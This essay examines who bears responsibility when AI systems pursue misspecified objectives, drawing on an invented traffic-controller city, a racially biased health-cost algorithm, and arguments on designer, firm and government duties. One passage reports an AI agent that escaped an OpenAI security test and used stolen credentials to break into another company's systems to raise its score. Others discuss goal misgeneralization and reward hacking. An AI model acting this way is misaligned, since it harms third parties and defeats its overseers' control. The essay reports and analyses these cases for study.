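# Who is responsible when an AI system is given the wrong objective: designers, firms and governments

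## How a reasonable goal causes harm, and what it means to be responsible

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems work by raising or lowering a number. A recommendation system raises the time people spend on a website, and a traffic controller lowers the minutes that cars stand at red lights. People choose which number the system should improve, and sometimes they choose one that looks sensible but leaves out something important, so improving it harms somebody. The system has not malfunctioned, and nobody intended the harm. Lawyers, philosophers and policymakers disagree about who should answer for it: the people who picked the number, the companies that sold and ran the system, or the governments that wrote the rules or ordered the system. They disagree partly about facts and partly about words, since "responsible" has several meanings that often apply to different parties.

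### Objectives and proxies

The number is the system's *objective*, the quantity that people build or tell it to make as large or as small as possible. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, explain why problems start with the objective. Training a machine-learning system means adjusting its internal settings, little by little, until a mathematical function gives a better value. Somebody has to write that function, but most of what people want is not already in mathematical form. So designers use a *proxy*, something measurable that stands in for what people want, such as health spending for health need.

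Amazon once built a tool that rated job applicants from one to five stars. The company wanted strong candidates but had no direct way to measure strength, so its engineers trained the tool on the résumés of people Amazon had already hired. The tool then gave high marks to applicants who resembled them. Most of the similarities were harmless, but some reflected gender. The tool marked down résumés containing words like "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and the engineers took several months to notice. It is unclear how much Amazon used the tool.

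Rudner and Toner distinguish three things that are easy to confuse: what the designer wants, what the designer writes into the system, and what the system does. The designer of a robot that carries a mug wants the mug to arrive soon and nothing to break. The designer might write this as a formula that penalises the robot for arriving late, going to the wrong location or passing too close to other objects. The robot's behaviour may match neither the wish nor the formula.

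A *misspecified objective* looks reasonable but leaves out or misstates something that matters, so that pursuing it well causes harm. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the technical literature, defines the problem more exactly. Let V be the real value of an outcome and P the score that the proxy objective gives it. The proxy is misspecified whenever it fails to keep outcomes in the order that V puts them in, for instance when V ranks outcome A above outcome B and P ranks B above A. At least when outcomes are certain, a proxy can be very wrong about amounts and do no damage if it still puts the best option first. The survey links the problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people turn it into a target. Early in training, a higher score usually does mean better work, but further optimization leads the system to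 unusual outputs for which this is no longer true.

Some gap between an AI system's objective and what its designer intended may be unavoidable. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that no explicit function can fully capture a developer's intentions, even with unlimited computing power. If that is right, a gap alone cannot show that somebody was careless, because every objective would have one. But this doesn't excuse any particular gap. The argument concerns general-purpose AI, where the intentions are endless, while a gap in a narrow system might be closed by adding one line to its objective.

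Both of these technical definitions use what developers want as the standard, so a designer who cares nothing for the people affected can still write a perfect objective. Rudner and Toner acknowledge that a well-specified system can still do harm if its designer is malicious or merely indifferent. For questions of responsibility, it is more useful to ask the wider question of whether the objective leaves out something that matters to the people it affects.

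### An invented city

In this fictional example, a city has two districts, North and South, with equal populations. Each emits 50 tonnes of exhaust pollutants a year. The city government asks for lower exhaust emissions. A developer supplies a traffic controller, software that times the signals and so influences where cars go. Its objective is to minimise the two districts' combined emissions. An operating company runs the controller.

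| Outcome (tonnes a year) | North | South | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the controller | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Controller minimises the total | 20 | 70 | 90 |
| Same, but no district may get worse | 44 | 50 | 94 |

The controller succeeds in lowering total emissions by moving traffic from North to South, which saves 30 tonnes in North and adds 20 in South. Any shift that saves more in one place than it adds in the other lowers the total. South's emissions rise by 40%, and its residents lose €2 million.

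The bottom row shows that a single extra rule would have kept South at 50 and still cut the total by 6 tonnes, compared with the 10 tonnes that the unrestricted controller saved. That loss is small, but somebody has to decide whether South's air is worth 4 tonnes. The software and the 70 tonnes are the same whatever city officials wanted, but their preference determines whether the objective was misspecified. If, shown both rows, they would have picked 94, the objective was misspecified even by the narrow test, since it ranked 90 first. If they would have picked 90, the objective matched their wishes, and South's objection is to a policy.

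A competent engineer might minimise total emissions because this is the right objective for some pollutants. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever a car emits it. But soot and nitrogen dioxide harm the people who live nearby, so it matters where they are emitted. An engineer who minimises the total for these pollutants out of habit will write an objective that looks normal but ignores where the harm falls.

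A designer who adds up the districts also takes a side on a moral question, perhaps without noticing. *FairSCOSCA* (Riehl, Weiss and colleagues, 2026), a study of traffic signals, sets out four competing notions of fairness in the field. Utilitarians care about the overall benefit, so they would choose the total of 90 tonnes. Rawlsians, after the philosopher John Rawls, want the worst-off to do as well as possible, so they would choose the total of 94, where the dirtier district has 50 tonnes instead of 70. Egalitarians want equal shares and might prefer the original 50 and 50 to either. Harsanyians, after the economist John Harsanyi, borrow from both Rawls and the utilitarians and look for the best average, which with two equal districts is the same as looking for the lowest total.

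Real traffic systems raise the same difficulty. The closest match to the invented city is a simulation of the San Francisco Bay Area by Kuncheria, Walker and Macfarlane (2021), in *Socially-Aware Evaluation Framework for Transportation*. They modelled about 19 million trips in a day and compared three ways of routing them: each driver takes the quickest route, a planner minimises everyone's total travel time, or a planner minimises total fuel. They warned that saving fuel might send more vehicles through neighbourhoods. The journal version, *Socially-aware evaluation framework for transportation*, reports that it did. Traffic on residential streets and around minority schools was worse under both of the planner's strategies than when each driver took the quickest route. Disadvantaged neighbourhoods carried a disproportionate load under all three. Because this is a simulation, it shows what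 such an objective would do, but no city is responsible for the results.

Traffic signals already in use have a milder form of the problem. Two control systems, SCOOT and SCATS, run more than 60,000 junctions in 565 cities. According to Riehl and colleagues, both put efficiency first and largely leave fairness out of their design, so drivers on quiet side roads wait while the main road flows. In a simulation of five junctions in Esslingen, Germany, the researchers took into account how long cars on the opposing roads had already waited, and cut green phases short when few cars were using them. Long waits and inequality fell, with little or no loss of efficiency. Fairness involves a trade-off of 4 tonnes in the invented city, but sometimes a system can be made fairer with almost no loss and nobody has asked for it.

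Changing only an AI system's objective can greatly change its effects. *Momentum Based Reward Design for Low Emission Traffic Signal Control* (Mundane, Manoharan and Singh, 2026) compares controllers trained for one simulated junction with the same learning method, network and settings but different rewards. Traffic emitted about 28,400 grams of carbon dioxide when the controller was rewarded for low waiting time and about 14,300 grams when it was rewarded for keeping vehicles moving, even though the second reward did not include emissions.

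### Other routes to the same harm

South could reach 70 tonnes for reasons unrelated to a bad objective. An investigator has to tell the possible causes apart, because different people are responsible for each. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a paper about far larger disasters, lists poorly specified objectives as one cause alongside unexpected generalisation, harmful human use and unsafe institutional incentives, and none of these requires a hostile machine.

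Suppose a programmer makes a mistake and the readings from South's sensors never reach the controller, which then treats the district as perfectly clean. This is a coding error, because the designers specified the objective they meant but the program computes something else.

Or suppose an official who wants quiet streets in North orders the controller to send lorries south. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines misuse as a user intentionally instructing an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. The order fits this definition because the official planned the harm, or at least accepted it.

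The hardest case to recognise is *goal misgeneralization*, in which the designers specify the right goal but the system learns a different one. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with a simulated agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order. The researchers used a correct reward and trained the agent alongside an expert bot that knew the order, but the agent learned to follow the bot. When they swapped in a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too. It still avoided obstacles well, and it kept following the bot despite penalties it could observe. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which was an ordinary failure because the agent had lost the skill itself. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives a simpler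 example, a game-playing agent that was rewarded only for collecting a coin but learned to run to the end of the level.

In the invented city, misgeneralization could occur even if the designers include the rule that no district may get worse. They might train the controller on months when roadworks keep South half empty, so keeping cars out of North always scores well and never breaks the rule. When the roadworks end and the traffic returns, the controller still keeps cars out of North.

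Rudner and Toner's distinctions help identify what went wrong. An objective is misspecified if it departs from what its designers wanted, or ought to have wanted. If the system's behaviour departs from the written objective, the investigator should look for a coding error or a failure of learning. In practice, these cases can be hard to tell apart. Mundane and colleagues trained one controller with a reward for low waiting time, and it ended with waits of 320 seconds. Another, rewarded for *reductions* in waiting time, ended with waits of 4.4 seconds. Both formulas were meant to produce short waits, so the bad result looks more like a failure of learning than a wrong goal, but a person chose the formula that the system failed to learn from. The failures can also combine. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that designers may specify a goal imperfectly and the system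 may then generalise it badly.

The Google DeepMind paper sorts harms partly by who has bad intent. It defines misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent. A traffic controller with no information about people's lungs can't knowingly damage them, so the harm it does falls under what the paper calls mistakes. Shah, Irpan and colleagues think that ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual rollout, can greatly reduce mistakes. This matters for responsibility because if routine testing would catch a failure, somebody was in a position to catch it. The remaining category is structural risk, where changing one person's behaviour or one system's controls would not have prevented the harm. The invented city doesn't fit that category, because one extra rule would have prevented the harm there.

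They also say that their categories overlap, and Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, doubts that such categories help much with specific scenarios. She argues that outcomes depend on how several parties' choices interact. Her example is Bob, who buys an AI business strategist that will save his company, although he suspects that such systems will end up controlling everything within a few hundred years. Bob has misused the technology, the AI has values of its own, and for the legislators it may be an accident. The categories can also blur within a few months in the invented city. If the operating company sees South's figures climbing and says nothing because its fee depends on the total, an honest error about the objective is turning into something closer to misuse.

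*Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) describes a 2023 US class action against the insurer UnitedHealth Group over an algorithm named nH Predict. Families of deceased patients alleged that the algorithm denied care physicians had approved, and that the company kept using it despite knowing it had a 90% error rate, because it expected fewer than 1% of patients to appeal. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says the tool was only a guide and never made coverage decisions. If the families are right, the company did something much worse than choose a bad objective. If the tool was only a guide, whoever made the coverage decisions deserves more scrutiny than the algorithm.

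### Four meanings of "responsible"

Even after we know what went wrong, we still have to decide who is responsible and in what sense. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) builds on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's classification, which separates being a cause, having a role with duties, being legally liable and being morally responsible.

*Causal contribution* is the least demanding. Porter and colleagues use a test from legal theory, under which something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the result. In the invented city, three causes meet this test: a request that did not mention districts, an objective that added the districts together, and a company that ran the controller without stepping in. The test does not single out a main cause, so it will always identify several. *Human Attribution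 of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes a dense web of contributing factors from which society, and eventually the legal system, has to select.

*Blame* is moral responsibility for something that has already happened, and it has more conditions. On Porter and colleagues' account, the person must have been a cause, had a real choice, and been able reasonably to foresee the consequences. To deserve resentment or punishment, the person must also have fallen short of a duty or a standard of care for others. A designer who had no way of learning that the controller would move traffic between districts does not meet the foresight condition, even if the designer's formula clearly caused the harm.

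*Liability* is a legal obligation to pay for or repair a harm. It sometimes follows blame fairly closely, as in *negligence*, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. In common-law countries, negligence requires that the defendant owed the victim a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm was of a kind the duty covered. But *strict liability* does not depend on whether the defendant was careless, and *vicarious liability* makes an employer pay for an employee's wrongs. A firm may therefore owe South's residents money even if none of its managers did anything shameful. Someone may also deserve blame for a harm that no court will compensate.

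*Forward-looking duty* is an obligation to prevent or correct a harm, whoever is to blame for it. If a new operating company takes over the controller the day after South reaches 70 tonnes, it did not cause the harm, but it has to act the next morning if its contract puts it in charge of the signals. Porter and colleagues add that such duties should be clear, achievable and free of conflict with the holder's other duties. A deadline that leaves an engineer no time to check the results by district creates such a conflict.

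Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks that debates about AI focus too much on attribution and liability. On her view, being responsible also means owing reasons to the people one's actions affect, before and after the event, so South's residents can demand an explanation from the city whether or not anyone owes them money. She draws on the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who held that people share a responsibility beyond liability if they take part in processes that produce injustice or benefit from the institutions behind them. North's residents would then share responsibility because they gained cleaner air, even though they did nothing wrong.

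In a real accident, the different meanings of "responsible" can apply to very different parties. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. The safety driver had been negligent and pleaded guilty to endangerment. Porter and colleagues recount that she alone carried criminal liability, although there were well-documented engineering failures and prosecutors did not charge Uber's self-driving unit. She was also the person closest to the accident, and they treat the case as an example of a "liability sink", a person who absorbs the legal consequences of failures further up the chain of responsibility.

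An AI system can cause harm but cannot be responsible for it. No legal system treats AI systems as legal persons, and Porter and colleagues argue that they are not moral agents because they cannot choose to act otherwise. Responsibility must therefore lie with people and institutions, unless there is a *responsibility gap*, where a machine causes harm for which no person seems fully to blame.

### Who did what

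The *designer* is the person or team who chooses the objective and puts it into the system. The *developer* is the company that builds and supplies the system, and usually employs the designer. The *deployer* is the company or public body that uses the system in its own activities. One firm may be both developer and deployer. Governments make the rules for everyone else, and they also use or buy AI systems. The invented city's government is a buyer, and because the signals are public, it could also count as a deployer, alongside the company it pays to run them.

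Here is what each party did, with some further invented facts.

| Party | What it chose | What it knew | What it could have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| City government | To ask for lower exhaust emissions, without mentioning districts | People in both districts breathe the exhaust; it had no forecast for either | Its request, by ruling out a rise in any district |
| Designers at the developer | To minimise the total | A total carries no information about location; nobody had asked them about districts | The objective, by adding the rule at a cost of 4 tonnes |
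| Developer | To test the controller on the total and to sell it on that result | Its simulator could report each district separately | Its tests, by showing the city both outcomes and asking which it preferred |
| Operating company | To run the controller as delivered | Its monthly readings showed South getting worse | Its response, by warning the city or going back to the old signal timings |

Any one of these changes, made early enough, could have prevented most or all of the damage to South. Each party also has a defense. The city asked for cleaner air and hired specialists to deliver it. The designers built what the customer ordered, and the developer met its contract. The operating company had no authority to rewrite the objective.

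Small changes to the facts would strengthen some of these replies and defeat others. This would happen if the designers had raised the matter of districts and the city had refused to give up the 4 tonnes. It would also happen if the developer had run the district figures but kept them out of its sales presentation, or if the operating company had received only the citywide total. The controller and the €2 million would be the same in each case.

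## The case for holding designers responsible

Several parties contributed to the harm in the invented city, but only the designers wrote the formula that added the two districts together. On one view, whoever chooses an objective should be the first to answer for what the system does in pursuing it. The system has only the purposes people give it, and the person who chooses the objective is usually best placed to notice what it leaves out.

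In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) compares policy definitions of AI from 2019 to 2026 and finds that they increasingly leave out the people who design and train the systems. He approves of one line in the UN panel's report, which attributes harm mainly to "design and deployment decisions" and not to individual outputs, but he argues that the panel's definition of AI undermines it.

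### Hilbert's five layers

*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) gives the fullest recent argument for tracing responsibility back to the objective. Hilbert, a communication scholar at the University of California, Davis, published the article in October in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

He begins by contrasting machine learning with ordinary programming, in which a programmer gives the computer data and a recipe to follow. In machine learning, people supply the data and a goal, and the computer works out the recipe. Somebody therefore has to set the goal before any learning starts.

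Hilbert checks this claim against each main type of machine learning. In supervised learning, people label the examples and choose the penalty for wrong answers. In reinforcement learning, they choose a reward. DeepMind's Atari-playing agent discovered by itself how to tunnel through a wall of bricks, but people had told it to maximise its reward. Chatbots first learn to predict the next word, a proxy people chose for learning to use language, and then adjust to people's ratings of their answers. Even in "unsupervised" learning, a researcher decides what the system should achieve, such as compressing data so that it can rebuild the original. Hilbert compares this to an employee who is still following orders when a manager sets the targets but leaves the methods open.

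He writes that "it takes a village to raise an AI" and divides the village into five layers, rather than concluding that whoever picked the objective is responsible for everything.

| Layer | Who acts | What they decide | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective | Investors, developer | What the system should optimise | The system's basic abilities, tendencies and known ways of failing |
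| 1. Training | Developer | Data, architecture, feedback | The same as layer 0 |
| 2. Deployment | Provider, deployer | Application, audience, instructions, safeguards | Whether the system suits the use, and what they promised or warned about |
| 3. Use | User | Prompts, including deliberate misuse | Their instructions, and whether they heeded warnings |
| 4. Care after deployment | Users, operators | Whether to watch for harm and correct it | Failing to act on signs of harm |

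Hilbert asks three questions at every layer. The first, *attribution*, is whether a party's conduct was intentional, and under what description. A developer may intend to "predict spending" without intending to "overlook sick patients". The second, *causation*, is whether the choices at that layer contributed to the harm and whether the party could have foreseen it. If nobody aimed at the harm, this depends on whether harm of that kind was a foreseeable risk and whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced it. The third, *apportionment*, is what share of the responsibility each party should bear, given the first two answers. Hilbert thinks courts already ask these questions under other names when people sue AI companies.

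Each party's share of responsibility depends on how specific its intent was, which Hilbert explains with dice. A manufacturer who makes a one-sided die knows which face will land up, while the maker of a fair six-sided die chooses only the odds. Suppose rolling the same number five times in a row causes damage. Hilbert puts the chance at 0.01%, which is about right for one particular number; for any number it is nearer 0.08%. The maker can't claim to be surprised when such a streak eventually comes, but a clear warning might shift responsibility to the person rolling. On this account, a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, is a die with an enormous number of sides. Its developer chooses the process that makes some words more likely than others, but not the words any user sees.

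A misspecified objective fits this analogy awkwardly. A system that pursues the objective well will produce the harm again and again, not as a rare streak. The designer has in effect made a one-sided die without looking at the face, so the outcome was nearly certain but the designer did not know it. Hilbert grades culpability on the scale of criminal law, from purpose through knowledge and recklessness down to negligence. A designer who never looked belongs near the bottom of that scale, and one who suspected the problem and carried on belongs higher.

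Hilbert also borrows from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that people who choose an end also intend the means they take to it. This supports his case less than he suggests, because in machine learning the designer chooses the end and leaves the means to the computer. Designers who never learned that their controller reduces emissions by moving traffic did not take that means in Anscombe's sense, so the case against them has to rest on what they could have foreseen.

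Hilbert discloses that he has given expert testimony in current litigation over social media algorithms and AI, and he thanks a lawyer who represents people suing the platforms. These ties are a reason to be careful with his reading of the court cases, but they matter less for his technical premise, which anyone can check against a textbook.

### Health spending as a proxy for health need

The best evidence that a choice of objective can do harm by itself comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, published by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues in 2019. The paper examined commercial software that US health systems used to pick patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored about 200 million people a year. Outside researchers can rarely see how such software works, but this team had its inputs, outputs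 and objective, along with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015.

The software was meant to find patients with the greatest health needs. Insurance records contain no entry for need, so its makers trained it to predict how much each patient would cost the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

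Black and white patients with similar scores went on to cost almost the same. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, the average was $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But Black patients were much sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions against 3.8, or 26.3% more, and at any given score they also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. This was because the health system spent $1,801 less a year on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and child care, to distrust, and to the way doctors treat Black patients. Accurate predictions of spending therefore understated Black patients' needs, even though race was not an input. The software could rank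 a healthier white patient above a sicker Black one, and this kind of wrong ordering makes a proxy misspecified.

The study's best-known figure comes from a simulation. To remove the racial gap in health at a given score, the researchers swapped healthier white patients just above the threshold for sicker Black patients just below it, which raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation did not involve retraining the algorithm, so *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) is wrong to present the increase as the effect of switching the target from cost to illness.

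A separate experiment did test a change of target, and its effect was smaller. The team trained three new algorithms in the same way on the same data, changing only what each one predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The patients flagged by the algorithm that predicted chronic conditions accounted for modestly less of all spending than those flagged by the one that predicted total cost (12.1% compared with 16.5%), but more of the chronic illness (14.8% compared with 10.5%).

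The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own national data from about 3.7 million patients. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. When the researchers and the company replaced the target with an index that combined health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

Doctors did little to correct the error, although they saw the scores alongside patients' records and could use their own judgement. Of the patients who ended up in the programme, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing the patients in each score band with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%. This finding helps the case for holding designers responsible more than any argument about intent does, because the doctors' review left the mistake in the objective almost uncorrected.

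Hilbert's questions have fairly clear answers here, except on foreseeability. The makers deliberately chose to predict spending, and the experiment shows that this choice affected who got help. Researchers had understood for at least two decades that US medicine spends less on Black patients with the same needs, but nearly everyone in the field predicted costs, including non-profit hospitals, government agencies and academics. Obermeyer and colleagues themselves call the choice reasonable, since the programme existed partly to save money. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that the data scientists may not have realised how far unequal access to care would distort a cost-based proxy. On these facts, the makers clearly caused the harm but deserve only moderate blame. A company that made the same choice after 2019 would have a much weaker excuse.

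### After the study

Within weeks, New York regulators told UnitedHealth Group, which sold the software, to stop using it or show that there was no problem, as Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm* reports. A news item in the AI Incident Database quotes their letter, which called the results unlawful in New York "whether intentional or not". The regulators evidently thought the algorithm had broken a rule, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats the case as a lawful system that did wrong, and states that the algorithm had broken no regulator's rule. Another vendor, Milliman, tested two of its own models, which rely on diagnoses, and reported no sign of racial bias under the study's definition.

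Some of the original researchers later worked with dozens of health-care organisations, insurers, technology companies and regulators. In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) distinguish algorithms that have the right target but predict it poorly from algorithms that have the wrong target. Devices that estimate blood oxygen through the skin have the right target but work less well for Black patients, probably because their makers developed them mostly on white patients. Wrong targets were far more common. They are also harder to detect, because the usual accuracy checks only measure how well an algorithm predicts its target, not whether the target is right. The playbook concludes that a person has to state the ideal target and judge the algorithm against it. If this is right, it is a strong reason to place a duty on designers, since no routine test can identify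 a wrong target for them. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that found the least biased of three targets using only 1,024 patients, but people still had to propose the three targets.

Medical societies have meanwhile concentrated on removing race as an explicit input from clinical formulas. According to *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (2026), they have done so for lung function, kidney function, cardiovascular risk and vaginal birth after a caesarean. This remedy could not have fixed the spending algorithm, which never used race.

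US federal rules have a similar gap. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), health-care organisations must make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools with inputs that measure race, sex, age and similar traits, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. The duty falls on a tool's users, not its designers, and depends on the tool's inputs. The spending algorithm used age and sex, so hospitals would have had to examine it, but for a reason unrelated to its main flaw. The American College of Radiology reported that organisations had to comply by May 2025 but that the government's plans for enforcement were unclear.

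Federal policy has since become even less suited to cases like this one. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a final rule in which the US health department dropped disparate impact, a test that counts a practice as discriminatory if its effects are unequal, even if nobody intended them. People who choose a misspecified objective don't intend the harm, so a test based on intent will usually miss it.

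### Designers who follow orders

One objection is that designers are employees. Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, argues that AI engineers follow the orders of companies pursuing profit, and that they either don't know how to build better systems or are told not to. It seems unfair to blame an engineer for predicting costs if the company wants to save money.

Professional codes require more of engineers than obedience. The Association for Computing Machinery, the largest society of computing professionals, revised its code of ethics in 2018. Under the code, members should report signs that a system may cause harm, and may have to blow the whistle if managers do nothing. They should take extraordinary care over the risks of machine-learning systems, and if they cause harm unintentionally, they should undo or reduce it as far as possible. But the association's main sanction is to expel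 a member, and people don't need to be members to write software. By contrast, an engineer who signs off the plans for a bridge usually needs a licence and can lose it.

Sharma would narrow this difference by requiring licences for engineers who build commercial AI products and letting the profession set its own technical and ethical standards. Engineers could then refuse an order by pointing to a standard that also binds their competitors. The health case shows the risk of relying on a profession's own standards. The Society of Actuaries, a professional body, had evaluated the ten most widely used risk algorithms by how accurately they predicted cost. A profession that wrote its standards at that time might well have required algorithms to predict cost, which was the wrong target.

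In common-law countries, employees who carelessly injure someone are personally liable even if they were doing their job. Vicarious liability makes the employer liable as well, without releasing the employee. In practice, however, victims normally pursue the employer, which has the money and the insurance. It can also be hard to show that an individual programmer owed a duty of care to a stranger, especially if the loss is purely financial.

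Engineers can be prosecuted for wrongdoing they knowingly take part in. In 2017 a US judge sentenced James Liang, a Volkswagen engineer, to 40 months in prison for his part in designing software that cheated emissions tests. Serving his employer's goals did not protect him. But Liang knew what the software was for, whereas an engineer who picks a bad proxy in good faith does not know that it will hurt anyone.

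Following orders only partly excuses a designer, because a business goal seldom dictates a formula. The makers of the health software could have used any of the three targets for the same programme, since each predicted the others' outcomes reasonably well. Whoever turned "find the patients who need help" into a variable had some discretion. It is fair to expect an engineer in this position to tell managers what the chosen target leaves out and to offer an alternative. If the managers refuse it, most of the blame passes to them.

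Hilbert's argument also supports holding responsible whoever had authority over the objective, even if someone else typed it in. The first row of his table names investors and the developer, but not individual programmers.

### Uses the designer did not foresee

Designers may also not know how customers will use their system. Hilbert addresses this by holding deployers responsible for the context they choose. If a customer removes a model's safeguards, some responsibility shifts from the developer to the customer.

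The objection has little force for software with a single purpose. The makers of the health algorithm sold it to find patients for care programmes, so they knew how hospitals would use it. The customer may well be the one who doesn't know what the software predicts. In a worked example from the playbook, the head of a hospital team describes a "risk engine" but can't say which variable it predicts. It predicts next year's costs, according to the developer's promotional materials. Hospitals that don't know the objective can't judge whether it suits their purpose, which is a reason for designers to state it prominently.

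With general-purpose models the objection is much stronger. A developer who trains a model to predict the next word has chosen an objective with no particular connection to hospitals or schools. In Hilbert's example, a user gives a chatbot with web search a prompt about a school shooting, then asks for the map of a specific high school and for local gun stores, and the chatbot raises no alarm. Hilbert places responsibility mainly on the designer of the chat interface, who cut the chatbot's memory between turns and added no safeguards, and less on the developer of the underlying model. This seems right, but it weakens the claim that responsibility follows the objective. The objective explains nearly all of the harm from the health software but very little of the harm from the chatbot, where later choices matter more.

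A company can also no longer say that it didn't know who was using its product once it has estimated how many of its users may be vulnerable. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Hilbert calculates that, with 900 million weekly users, this is 630,000 people. In his view, a company that sells its service to so many vulnerable people has become a deployer as well as a developer.

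### AI systems that help to design AI systems

Hilbert assumes that a human chose the goal, but AI systems now help design other AI systems. If an engineer tells an AI agent to build a traffic controller that lowers emissions, and the agent writes total citywide emissions into the objective, then no person chose that measure.

Hilbert discusses a similar arrangement, in which one model generates the reward signal that trains another. He thinks this lengthens the chain of human intent without breaking it, because somebody instructed the supervising model. He also thinks that unexpected behaviour in the service of a human goal deepens the responsibility of those who set the goal. In July 2026, for example, an AI agent broke out of a security test at OpenAI, where evaluators had switched off its safety filters to measure its raw ability. Over four and a half days it used stolen credentials to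 get into the systems of an unconnected company in an attempt to raise its test score. Nobody had told it to do this, but people had told it to score well and had removed the safeguards. Hilbert thinks the chain would break only if a system could replace its objective with one that owed nothing to human input, and he says that no existing system can.

This reply is hard to refute because it requires so little. If any human instruction is enough, however vague or distant, the chain is unbroken in every case, even in goal misgeneralization, where the system learns a goal that nobody wrote. An unbroken chain is then almost no guide to how much anyone is to blame. Hilbert has to rely on his other tests, specific intent and foreseeability, and both get weaker as AI does more of the designing. The engineer who asked for lower emissions had a less specific intent than one who wrote out the sum by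 hand. On Hilbert's scale the first engineer is less culpable, so designers could reduce their responsibility by handing the work to a machine.

A duty to check the machine's work would close this loophole. Pennock (2026) defends such a duty for science in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*. Pennock argues that because AI agents can't answer for their own research, the scientists who use them must oversee the agents, disclose what they did and answer questions about the results. According to an article on AIhub, blaming a failure on a system's "autonomous nature" draws attention away from the decisions people made about its training, permissions and deployment.

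If designers have the same duty, they are responsible for the objectives they accept as well as those they choose, and they may be at fault for failing to read what an agent wrote. How much this duty can achieve depends on whether a person can read the objective. The sum of two districts' emissions takes one line of code, and a careful engineer could spot the problem in a minute. But when one model trains another through millions of judgements, an engineer can check only a sample of them.

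## The case for holding firms responsible

A designer usually sets the objective once, before anyone uses the system, but the firm that sells or runs the system keeps making decisions about it for as long as it is in service. People who would hold firms responsible think these later decisions often matter more than the original objective, because a mistake that was hard to see at the start can be obvious after a few months of results.

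### Goal, profit, knowledge and control

Managers decide what a system is for. An engineer may choose the variable it optimizes, but does so to serve a business goal, such as longer visits to a website or lower medical costs. Managers also set the deadline and the testing budget, so an engineer who misses a problem for lack of time was working within limits the company set.

The company also keeps the profits. This bears on who should pay, though profit alone doesn't show that anyone did wrong. In the invented city, South's residents never agreed to the traffic controller and gained nothing from it. If they have to absorb the €2 million, they are in effect subsidising the firms that profited from the controller.

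Blame depends mostly on what someone knew or could have known. A designer who could not have foreseen a harm has an excuse when the system goes live, but a company that receives monthly figures soon loses that excuse because it can see the harm in them. A company can also hold information that no single employee has. If one team handles complaints, another runs tests and a third watches revenue, each person can truthfully say that they saw only part of the problem. Holding the company responsible for the whole problem gives it a reason to combine what its teams know.

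The company can also withdraw a system, or go back to an earlier version, without understanding why the system behaves as it does. Doing so may cause some harm, for instance if a hospital depends on the software, but the company is usually the only party that can do it quickly.

In the invented city, these powers are split among the city government, the developer and the operating company. The argument is much stronger when one company has all of them, as in two of the most prominent cases of 2026.

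### Engagement as an objective

Social media companies try to increase *engagement*, which is roughly how long and how often people use a service. In March 2026, in *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google's YouTube had negligently designed services that addicted a child. The jurors ruled on the services' features rather than a formula, but those features served the goal of keeping people on the service.

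The plaintiff, a 20-year-old Californian called Kaley, started using YouTube at 6. She was on Instagram by 9 according to *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026), or by 11 according to *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (Michigan Public, 2026). She testified that she was on social media "all day long" as a child, ran to the school bathroom to check her likes, and developed depression and a distorted view of her body.

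Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects technology companies from liability for what their users post. Kaley's lawyers therefore challenged the design of the companies' services rather than the posts, citing feeds that never end, videos that play automatically, constant notifications and beauty filters. The court instructed the jurors to disregard the content of anything she had watched or read.

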